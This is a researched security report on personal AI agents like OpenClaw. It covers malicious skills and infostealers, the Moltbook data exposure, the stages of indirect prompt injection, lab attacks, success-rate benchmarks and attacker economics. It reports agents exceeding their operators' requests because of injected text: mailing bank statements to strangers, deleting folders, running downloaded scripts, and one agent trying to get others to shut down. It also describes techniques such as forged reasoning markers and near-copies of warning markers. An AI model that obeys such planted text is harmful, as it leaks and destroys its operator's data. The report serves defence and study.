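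### How malicious skills reach the machine

Attackers can break in through skills without exploiting a flaw in the software. Many legitimate skills come with setup steps, such as downloading a program or pasting a line into the command line, according to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service. Users have learned to follow these steps, so an attacker can put a harmful download or command among them.

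Before the large malware campaigns came to light, O'Reilly published a skill on ClawHub called "What Would Elon Do?" with a harmless backdoor, then used a weakness in the download counter to make it look more popular. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. HackerNoobTips' *The #1 Most Downloaded AI Skill Was Malware* puts the number of real developers at 16. Although that number is small, the experiment showed that a high download count was no evidence of safety.

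HackerNoobTips also describes Cisco's scan of the registry's most downloaded skill. This appears to have been O'Reilly's skill, so the two stories are probably one case rather than independent discoveries of malware. O'Reilly was an outsider when he made the demonstration, but he later became OpenClaw's security adviser, according to his own site, *Jamieson O'Reilly*. His statements since then come from someone with a role in the project.

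Real attackers used similar methods on a larger scale. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 to what looked like a single campaign. They had names suggesting cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summaries, automatic updates or Gmail access, and 29 of the names were misspellings or variants of "ClawHub".

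Most of these attacks had the same steps:

1. The user installs a skill with a professional-looking description.
2. The description says that the skill won't work until the user installs a separate "prerequisite".
3. On Windows, the link leads to a password-protected archive, which many virus scanners can't open. On a Mac, it leads to a page with a line of text to paste into the command line.
4. The program or the pasted line installs malware, usually one that steals passwords.

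Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill of this kind that claimed to supply financial data but contained no financial function. Its text led the model to pass the installation instructions to the user, who would be more likely to trust them coming from the agent. OpenClaw's command rules did not help because the user ran the command instead of the agent.

A few skills worked differently. Two contained a working search tool in which one line, hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones, opened a connection for the attacker when the user ran a search. Someone who reviewed only the installation steps would have missed it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also describes skills that change how the agent behaves the next time it starts.

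### What share of skills was malicious

The shares that several security companies published in February range from about 8% to 20%. Besides Koi, the sources are Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* and *Technical Advisory*, and Gen Digital (2026), the company behind Gen Threat Labs.

| Source | Period | Malicious | Skills checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
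| Bitdefender, first analysis | First week of February | not given | not given | about 17% |
| Gen Digital | By February 4 | not given | not given | nearly 15% |
| Bitdefender, technical advisory | Initial scans | almost 900 | about 4,500 (implied) | nearly 20% |
| Koi, update | By February 16 | 824 | over 10,700 | 7.7% |

Between Koi's two rows, the number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the registry fell by a third because the registry grew even faster. If the first 341 are all among the later 824, about 6% of the newer skills were malicious. CyberDesserts later reported 1,184 malicious skills and a registry of more than 13,700, which is consistent with Koi's second figure.

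These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing malware, because one group can upload hundreds of near-identical skills that hardly anyone downloads. In Koi's first batch, 98% came from one campaign. None of the audits establishes how many people ran the malicious steps. The companies also sell security products and may define "malicious" differently.

Poorly designed skills are a separate problem from malware and should be counted separately. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk found 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) putting passwords or access keys into the model's input.

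Gen's announcement of February 4 reports 18,000 exposed OpenClaw installations and, as a separate finding, malicious instructions in 15% of "the skills seen". A second page from Gen Digital also applies the percentage to skills. In *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, published by Futurism, Tangermann mistakenly applies the percentage to installations, writing that more than 18,000 were exposed to the internet and that almost 15% of them contained malicious instructions. That would mean about 2,700 compromised agents. Gen's figure for installations is plausible, since it is close to the Censys count from four days earlier.

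### Screening on ClawHub, and what still got through

ClawHub responded to the February findings by having VirusTotal check published skills and by adding ClawScan, which analyses their code. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that this screening flags as malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that users could still download.

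Two of the five skills repeated the old trick with a false prerequisite, using a different server and different malware. An account published them on May 17 as assistants for stock traders, and they led to a password stealer for the Mac. One of the two passed the automated check. The third skill had 22 megabytes of filler in a text file, apparently because many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had already exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

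The last two contained no conventional malware. One was presented as a financial adviser and included instructions for the agent to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing a list on an outside server. The other led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. A virus scanner would find little in such a skill, because the harm comes from instructions that the agent follows using permissions it already has.

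OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to screen skills and document what each one does. Unit 42's work shows that a "pass" is not enough reason to install a skill. It doesn't report how many malicious skills the checks stopped, so it doesn't show how well the screening performs overall.

The freelancer can protect herself better by using few skills and reading every file in each one before installing it. She should refuse any skill whose instructions include pasting text into the command line or downloading an unrelated program. After installation, the most useful warning sign is a connection to a server that the skill's documentation doesn't mention. If she removes a suspicious skill, she should also check the computer's scheduled jobs, because some early "auto-updater" skills created jobs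 that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was gone.

### Malware that steals the agent's files

The malware behind most of these skills is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, tokens and files and sends them to criminals. In its audit, Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys, which let a user log in to other computers. Infostealers existed long before personal agents and also spread in other ways, so an operator who never visits ClawHub can still be infected.

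Such an infection does more damage on a machine with a personal agent because the agent stores so much in one place. Tenable notes that its readable files include user profiles and memories as well as login tokens and transcripts. A thief who copies the folder may get the keys to the agent's model account and chat channels, along with its notes about the operator's clients, habits and plans. The thief will still have those notes after the operator replaces any stolen passwords.

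At least one attacker specifically targeted the agent's files. Koi found a supposed weather skill called rankaj that read the file where the agent kept its access keys and sent the contents to an outside web address, without needing elaborate malware.

A VentureBeat report reposted by Claw Times describes a criminal listing offering access to a chief executive's computer. The seller promised the executive's conversations with an OpenClaw agent, the company's database, keys for a trading account and personal details about family and finances. The listing suggests that at least one seller thought an agent's memory would attract buyers. It doesn't show how the seller got in, and the description of the goods comes from the seller.

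The freelancer's separate server protects her only partly. A Mac infostealer on her laptop wouldn't run on a typical Linux server, but it could steal the SSH key to the server, which an attacker could then use to reach the agent's files. She can reduce the damage by protecting the key with a passphrase and giving the agent its own accounts with limited access. An infostealer may finish within minutes and leave no obvious trace on the laptop, so the first sign may be, for example, a login from an unfamiliar place or unexplained charges on the model account.

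### The open database behind Moltbook

Operators can also lose data through a service that their agents use. In early February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz reported that the database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, had no effective access rules, so anyone could read and change its contents using a key in the site's public code. Wiz found private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of the report.

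The tokens belonged to Moltbook accounts and did not by themselves give access to anyone's OpenClaw gateway, but some of the private messages contained access keys for other services. An outsider could also have changed posts to place text in front of every agent that read the site. This was a risk even to agents whose own accounts were of no interest to an attacker.

No setting on the freelancer's server would have prevented this. If her agent had an account there, she could have replaced its token and any key it had mentioned in a message, and checked for posts it had not written.

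## How text in an email or web page takes over the agent

Unlike the break-ins described so far, an indirect prompt injection does not need a flaw in the software or a user who installs something harmful. Even if the freelancer kept her gateway private, installed every update and removed all third-party skills, 60 emails a day from strangers would still reach the model.

### The stages of an injection

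In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that these attacks now resemble malware. They call them promptware because the harmful program is text that a language model carries out. They divide an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective, which means carrying out the attacker's original goal. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

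Suppose someone sends the freelancer an enquiry about a project, with a paragraph in it meant for her agent.

1. The attacker places the text. It can be in plain view, in letters the same colour as the background, or in special characters that a model reads but many programs don't display. It can also be inside an image.
2. The agent reads it. The hourly mail check adds the email to the model's input, which completes initial access. Nothing harmful has happened yet.
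3. The model treats the text as an instruction. If the request is one that the model learned in training to refuse, the attacker also needs a jailbreak, a way of phrasing it that gets around the training. Brodt and colleagues count this as privilege escalation. Forwarding a file is part of a personal agent's normal work, so an attacker who wants only that may not need this stage.
4. A tool call follows. The attacker doesn't have to know what is on the server, because the text can tell the model to look for files and tools first (reconnaissance). The agent then sends the contracts or runs the command. Its permissions set the limit on the damage.
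5. The change persists or spreads. The agent may save the instruction in a file that it reads again later, or copy it into messages to other people's agents.

Some attacks delay the tool call by telling the agent to wait for a trigger, such as the user next saying thanks. The harmful action then follows the user's own message, possibly long after the agent read the email.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. An email that stays in the mailbox can take effect again whenever a search brings it up, which may never happen. Text that gets into the agent's long-term memory influences every later session. With either kind, an attacker can add command and control by having the agent fetch new instructions from a web page, which lets the attacker change the goal after the first email. An injection can also spread through the agent's outgoing mail. In a March 2024 demonstration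 called Morris II, a malicious email got AI email assistants to copy its text into the messages they sent, which then reached other assistants.

The researchers applied these stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 covered four or five. No attack covered all seven. The paper's abstract gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as at least 21, while its detailed table lists 22. Only two attacks established command and control through text alone, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot. Several others first got the agent to run ordinary malware, which then took over. The team chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend is better evidence of what has become possible than of what criminals do.

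### Email, calendar, web and group chat

The routes into the model differ in what an attacker must know or have, and in whether the operator has to do anything.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The address | Nothing, if the agent checks mail on a schedule |
| Calendar | The address, and a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations | Nothing, if a scheduled run reads the calendar; otherwise ask about appointments |
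| Web page | A page that the agent will visit, but no knowledge of the operator | Usually ask for a summary or a search that leads there |
| Group chat | An account in the group | Nothing, if the agent answers every member; otherwise address the agent while the message is still in its input |

Email is the most convenient way for an attacker to reach the freelancer, because her clients need to be able to find her address. The review by Brodt and colleagues includes a June 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email and required no click from the user. Calendar invitations can do similar damage. In an August 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, text in an invitation let the attacker control smart-home devices and spy on the user through Zoom.

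A single web page can affect every agent that reads it, but the attacker has to wait for agents to visit and has little control over whose agents they are. In a group chat, the attacker can choose the victim, see the agent's answers and try again. Joining the chat may be easy. In August 2024, a message in a public Slack channel was enough to make Slack's AI reveal data from private channels.

### Laboratory attacks on OpenClaw

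Four groups have published attacks on OpenClaw itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had 20 researchers test six agents for two weeks. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four phishing tests by Varonis, a data security company. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) gives HiddenLayer's full demonstration of remote control. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes the smallest test, by a journalist.

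| Test | Model | What the agent could use | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 (four agents), Claude Opus 4.6 (two) | Email, Discord, unrestricted commands on its own virtual machine | No count | At least ten significant breaches; some attacks failed |
| Varonis | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Gmail, browser, invented company data | Four scenarios under two sets of instructions; no count of repeats | Two scenarios leaked data under both sets |
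| McCauley and colleagues | Not stated | Commands, with no approval or sandbox | Not stated | Lasting remote control |
| Android Authority | Qwen3 8B, then four others | Throwaway Gmail, fake files, commands on a Raspberry Pi | Three requests; no count of repeats | Qwen3 carried out all three |

The web page in the HiddenLayer attack contained forged versions of the markers that OpenClaw uses to identify the model's reasoning, so the planted text looked like a conclusion the model had already reached. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent ran the attacker's script, which changed the file that controls the heartbeat checks. The agent then visited the attacker's server every 30 minutes for new tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent sent out the file containing the operator's access keys.

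OpenClaw placed warning markers around some outside content, but the team got past them with markers that differed by a few characters. The project has since replaced heartbeat, so this exact attack may no longer work. An attacker who can run commands could probably add a scheduled job instead.

The Android Authority test is close to the freelancer's situation. A scheduled job had the agent summarise unread email every five minutes. The journalist emailed it from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details. The agent searched the documents folder, picked out a fake bank statement and sent it as an attachment, although the email hadn't named a file. Further emails got it to delete the folder, supposedly to protect a birthday surprise, and to run a script from the internet.

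GPT-4o mini also sent the bank details and ran commands. GPT-5 Nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run the script without confirmation. They searched for the bank documents, but the test hit a usage limit before they could send anything. Every model went beyond the request to summarise.

The clearest indirect injection in *Agents of Chaos* involved a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. When someone reminded Ash to check the document, it tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned,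 and shared the link with another agent without being asked. The saved link gave the researcher a lasting way to control Ash remotely and a way to reach other agents, without hidden text or a software flaw.

Other agents gave away data in response to ordinary requests. One refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it. When a requester said the matter was urgent, Ash listed 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then supplied the text of nine. An impostor who copied the owner's display name failed to fool the agent in the channel where it had already seen the account's permanent ID, but succeeded in a new private channel. The agent then deleted its memory and configuration files.

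Obvious attacks were less successful. Encoded instructions, commands inside an image, false configuration settings and more than 14 variations of invented administrator tags all failed. Shapira and colleagues think the agent responded to what a request meant rather than to its format or claimed authority.

Varonis found a similar pattern. Its agent stopped before granting access to a malicious Google application because it had inspected the address behind the login request. But it forwarded cloud keys and database passwords when someone posing as "Dan", the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account about an emergency. It also gave away the records of 247 companies in response to a casual request for the week's customer export. Both attacks succeeded even under the stricter profile, which, as *Susceptible to phishing attacks* explains, contained explicit rules on checking identities.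 Under the looser profile, the agent also opened a gift-card scam and entered made-up login details before recognising the fraud.

Varonis calls this agent phishing and separates it from prompt injection, because the request is made openly and the agent fails to check who sent it. The difference matters little to the freelancer, since either way a stranger's email leads to a tool call she did not want. But a filter that looks for hidden commands could miss agent phishing messages, which are the more successful kind.

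These tests don't show how often such attacks work. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Varonis writes that additional email rules "measurably reduced compromise rates" but gives no rates. Much of the testing in *Agents of Chaos* also fell outside the single-operator use that OpenClaw supports. The email tests don't have that weakness, since they involved one operator with a mailbox.

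### How often attacks succeed against current models

To measure how often an attack works, testers must make many attempts under known conditions and count the failed ones too. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan, which built the competition with government institutes and model developers, held further rounds through August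 2026.

More recent figures from Gray Swan give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Some are from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, and others from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in late 2026.

| Model | Success within 15 attacks | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Opus 5 comparison |
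| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Tracker |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Opus 5 comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Opus 5 comparison |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Opus 5 comparison |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Opus 5 comparison |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Tracker |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* confirms the figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The other three figures in that comparison come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which describes 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* both draw on a TechCrunch report about the tracker, so they don't confirm each other. The Kimi figure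 is from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

The two sets may use different versions of the test, and the differences among the top four are too small to guide a choice, but the gap between top and bottom is large enough to guide one. By the tracker's figures, an operator who replaced Nemotron with Argon would cut the success rate by a factor of about 40 without changing any other setting.

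Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones, so operators who use a local model to keep their mail off a vendor's servers may be trading security for privacy. The Qwen3 model in the Android Authority test, which was small enough to run on an ageing gaming PC, flagged none of the three emails. Press accounts of the tracker give no figure for Step 5 Preview, the model that OpenRouter's customers used most with OpenClaw, so its users can't tell from them how it compares with other models.

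A vendor's headline figure may also cover a different kind of attack from the one that matters for an agent that reads email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. When the instructions were in content that an agent processed, as they would be in an email, its average failure rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high.

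Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. The freelancer's agent uses a browser, so she could learn little about its risk from a low rate in coding.

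The lowest published attack success rates usually include protections outside the model. In one browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards check what the model reads, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions. These protections can matter more than the choice of model. In an earlier browser test without safeguards, Anthropic measured success rates of 12.0% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% for the larger Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates were 2.4% and 1.4%. Anthropic built the safeguards for its own products, so an operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw probably doesn't get all of them and should plan with the higher figures.

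Even those may not transfer exactly, because the testers used their own scenarios rather than an OpenClaw installation with its own markers, files and tools. Gray Swan has started a bug bounty for attacks on complete agent products, which could narrow this gap.

### What repeated exposure does to a small rate

A low success rate for one message can still add up. If p is the chance that one hostile message succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n messages all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

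1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.1%, or one in a thousand, 100 hostile messages give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%. A thousand give 63%.

Only hostile messages count towards n, and the freelancer doesn't know how many she receives. If one in every hundred of her 60 daily emails from strangers contained an injection, she would get about 219 a year. At p = 0.1%, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 20%. If the share were one in ten thousand, she would get about two a year, and the chance would fall to 0.2%. Her risk therefore depends as much on the share of hostile mail as on the model, and that share depends on how attractive personal agents are to criminals.

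The same formula converts the 15-attack figures into success rates per attack. Nemotron's 94.3% becomes about 17%, and Argon's 2.3% becomes about 0.16%. An attacker would need to send roughly four messages to have an even chance of succeeding at least once against Nemotron, and about 450 against Argon.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each message has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the messages before it. In practice this can make the result too high or too low.

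Tests with many attempts show the first error. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate of strong attacks was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The likely reason for the gap is that some targets are easy and others very hard, so most of the easy ones fall early and later attempts go mainly to the hard ones.

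Suppose an attack has a 0.2% chance of succeeding per message against half of all installations and no chance against the rest, for an average of 0.1%. After 1,000 messages, it will have succeeded at least once against 86% of the vulnerable half, or 43% of all installations. If every installation had the same 0.1% chance, the share would be 63%. Copies of the same email are an extreme example, because a model that reliably ignores the text once will probably ignore the next thousand copies too.

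Conversely, a risk estimate based on early failed attacks can be too low, because attackers learn. According to *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded by using a new private channel.

Automated attackers can learn much faster. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections by trying one, observing the response and adjusting the next. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition environment, while people succeeded in only a small share. Early on, GPT-Red discovered an attack that uses a forged chain of reasoning, similar to the trick in HiddenLayer's web page. This attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but it now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

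OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and similar tools have been hard to build. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports that two earlier trained attackers found no successful attacks against leading models and so had nothing to learn from. Most criminals probably can't match GPT-Red now, but a success rate based on human attempts may soon be out of date.

An attacker can also improve the odds by continuing the conversation. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer exchanges. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in longer exchanges the success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, but fell against Amazon's Nova models. The tests were direct conversations with the models, so the results are more relevant to a group chat than to an email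 that gets no reply.

An attacker can also practise without contacting the victim. Anyone can install OpenClaw, connect the model they expect the freelancer to use and revise an email until it works. Attacks can carry over between targets. Some strategies in the competition worked for 21 of its 41 goals and across several model families. An attacker who finds such a strategy can use it in emails to thousands of operators, and those with similar setups may all be compromised on the same day.

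For bulk mail with the same text in every copy, the freelancer can treat the formula's result as a rough upper limit, provided that p fits her model and tools. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants her files in particular and has rehearsed on a similar installation, because even the first email could have a much better chance of working than one in a thousand.

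## When attacking personal agents pays

The amount of hostile mail the freelancer gets depends largely on whether criminals can profit from sending it. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that tools like OpenClaw give criminals a reason to attack a much broader population.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research separates scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so she needs victims who are visibly much wealthier than average, which makes a freelancer with ordinary savings a poor target.

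Personal agents weaken that protection. An attacker can send the same text to everyone, and each agent that obeys then searches its own operator's files for anything valuable. This gives the attacker something close to a targeted theft for the effort of a bulk mailing. In the Android Authority test, the email asked only for bank details, and the agent found the bank statement by itself.

In April 2026 Google made a similar argument about costs and benefits on its security blog. Indirect prompt injection was once considered exotic and difficult, and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Today's systems can do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work with agents, which makes attacks cheaper. Google therefore expects attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated in the near future, although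 its own scan of public web pages found mostly pranks and experiments. It gives no figures for what an attack costs or earns, so its argument suggests that attacks are becoming more profitable but doesn't show whether they pay yet.

### A simple profit model

Suppose a criminal plants one text on a number of web pages and waits for agents to read it. The expected profit is

Profit = N·r·s·v − K.

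| Term | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents in use | varies |
| r | Share of agents that read the planted text | 0.1% |
| s | Share of those that carry it out | 1% |
| v | Money the attacker keeps per success, on average | $500 |
| K | Cost of the whole campaign | $5,000 |

These values are round numbers chosen to show how the terms work together, not measurements. With them, each agent in use earns the attacker 0.001 × 0.01 × $500, or half a cent, so the campaign needs a million agents to recover its $5,000.

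| Agents in use | Agents that read the text | Agents that obey | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | $500 | −$4,500 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 5 | $2,500 | −$2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 30 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

An attacker would lose money if OpenClaw has half a million installations, as the press estimates, but would profit if it has three million users, as an unverified claim has it. Uncertainty about adoption is therefore enough by itself to change whether an attack is profitable.

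A successful text may also work more than once. If running it again cost only $1,000 (assumed), the second campaign would break even with 200,000 agents. This is one reason profitable attacks tend to continue and other criminals copy them.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) states that the average gain from any financially motivated crime must exceed its cost, and the model follows this condition. The average has to include failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. Criminals can misjudge the gain or the cost, and some campaigns will lose money, but few people will keep running one that does.

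### Bulk email needs fewer agents

With email, the attacker doesn't have to wait for agents to visit a page. He pays a small cost c for each message, and the important quantity becomes the share of recipients who have an agent reading their mail. If that share is q, a message earns q·s·v on average, so the mailing pays when

q > c/(s·v).

If a message costs $0.0001 and s and v keep their earlier values, the required share is 0.0001/(0.01 × 500), or one recipient in 50,000.

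The real share could already be higher than that. If five billion people use email (assumed) and each of half a million installations reads one person's mail, about one recipient in 10,000 has an agent. A million messages would cost $100 and reach 100 agents. One would obey, bringing in $500, for a profit of $400. At that rate, the attacker would recover $5,000 of preparation costs after about 12.5 million messages.

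Bulk email can therefore pay at a level of adoption where the web campaign loses money. The difference comes from r. Only one agent in a thousand finds the planted web page, but an agent that checks the mailbox every hour reads whatever arrives.

If spam filters stopped nine messages out of ten, the required share would rise to one in 5,000, and the mailing would lose money. It would also lose money if most agents in the target population had no access to email. But sending messages may cost much less than the model assumes. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley imagine a criminal who can spam 350 million people for $100. At that price, the required share would be one in 17.5 million. Their figure is also an illustration, but it suggests that the cost of sending is unlikely to be what holds attackers back.

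### Which assumption matters most

N, r, s and v are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the attacker's income. Doubling r, s or v therefore halves the number of agents needed to break even, and so does halving K. Every term has the same weight in the formula, but some of the assumed values could be further from the true ones than others.

| Term | Range, from bad to good for the attacker | Break-even at the bad end | Break-even at the good end |
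|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.01% to 1% | 10 million agents | 100,000 agents |
| s | 0.16% to 17% | 6.25 million agents | about 59,000 agents |
| K | $50,000 to $500 | 10 million agents | 100,000 agents |
| v | $0.18 to $5,000 | about 2.8 billion agents | 100,000 agents |

Each row changes one term and leaves the others at their first values. The ranges are also assumptions, though two have some basis. The range for s uses the results for Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron in Gray Swan's tests, converted to a rate per attack. The low value for v comes from an old market price. Herley cites research on criminals who sold access to infected computers in rich countries for $100 to $180 per thousand, or at most 18 cents each. An attacker who could only sell hijacked agents at that price would never recover his costs.

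The money kept per success is therefore the most important unknown. It also affects bulk email. If an attacker keeps 18 cents per success, one recipient in 18 would need to have an agent for the mailing to break even, instead of one in 50,000.

The share of agents that read a given text is also uncertain. Nobody seems to have measured it for web pages, and it must vary widely between an obscure blog and a site that thousands of agents check every day. An attacker who can post on a popular site might reach much more than 0.1% of agents.

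### What makes attacks more profitable

Identical software raises s across many installations. OpenClaw users share the same gateway code, default settings and markers around outside content, so a text that works on the attacker's own copy has a fair chance of working elsewhere. Users vary more in which model they choose, although one model is used far more than the others on OpenRouter.

Trading agents are a useful comparison. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) fed invented financial news to an agent that decides whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. They wrote 62 short texts and ran about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks. Fabricated news changed 62% of the decisions, compared with 14% for ordinary prompt injection. Two texts of about 30 words changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks, though neither had been tuned against the agent. The attacks also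 worked on models from different vendors.

Wang and Saxena point out that thousands of trading agents may read the same news under nearly identical instructions, so one false post could move many of them in the same direction at once. The attacker pays for one post regardless of how many agents read it, so N in the profit model grows while K stays the same. The comparison with the freelancer's agent is limited, because a trading agent exists to act on news, while the freelancer's agent has no general instruction to act on what strangers write. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. The larger GPT-4o resisted some types of false information completely but still fell for invented facts 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

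Running an agent unattended raises both r and s, because an agent on a schedule reads everything strangers send and nobody is there to stop a strange action halfway. Wang and Saxena compare this with 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Human traders had at least some time to question the report during those three minutes, whereas an agent can act on it immediately.

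Stored credentials and payment access raise v, the value of a compromised agent to an attacker. A single agent that follows an attacker's instructions can open the user's mailbox, cloud storage and model account. Access that lasts for weeks is worth more than one stolen file because the attacker can wait for a large invoice or a new password to arrive. A saved card gives the attacker a more direct way to get money, though the card's limit caps how much they can take with it.

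Automation lowers K and may also raise v. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will let criminals adapt an attack to each victim. Until now, an attacker who reached millions of people had to make money from something nearly all of them had in common, but a model can search each person's data for whatever is worth most. Models also make it worthwhile to look for easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, which would include many small agent projects and skills. Carlini and colleagues found some of these attacks still too expensive to run widely, but they expect the incentive to grow as models get cheaper. Models have improved a great deal since the paper was written in May 2025, so fewer of these attacks are probably too expensive now.

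### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most ordinary internet users have come to no harm, despite decades of warnings from security researchers. Those warnings resemble the argument so far about personal agents, which seems to imply that criminals should already be attacking every agent they can find.

Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why so few accounts are hijacked when so many people have poor password habits. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users with a hijacked account below 5% a year. There were far too few criminals for each of two billion people to have one looking for their weakest point.

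A criminal who wants the freelancer's money in particular will look for her weakest defence and use it. But when a criminal sends the same attack to millions of people, the profit depends on the average result, including all the failures. If enough people resist, the attack loses money and the criminal drops it, which also protects the people who would have fallen for it.

Attacking people who use their dog's name as their bank password shows how quickly the average return can shrink. Suppose that 1% of people have such a password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people. Now suppose that 100 criminals try the same attack. They all get into the same few accounts and have to share the money, so each criminal's average return falls by another factor of 100.

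Similarly, an injection makes money only if the agent reads the text, obeys it, has a suitable tool and has access to something the attacker can turn into cash. The model's $500 is an average over every agent that obeys, including those with nothing worth taking. If only one in ten of these agents yields any money, that one has to yield $5,000 to produce the $500 average.

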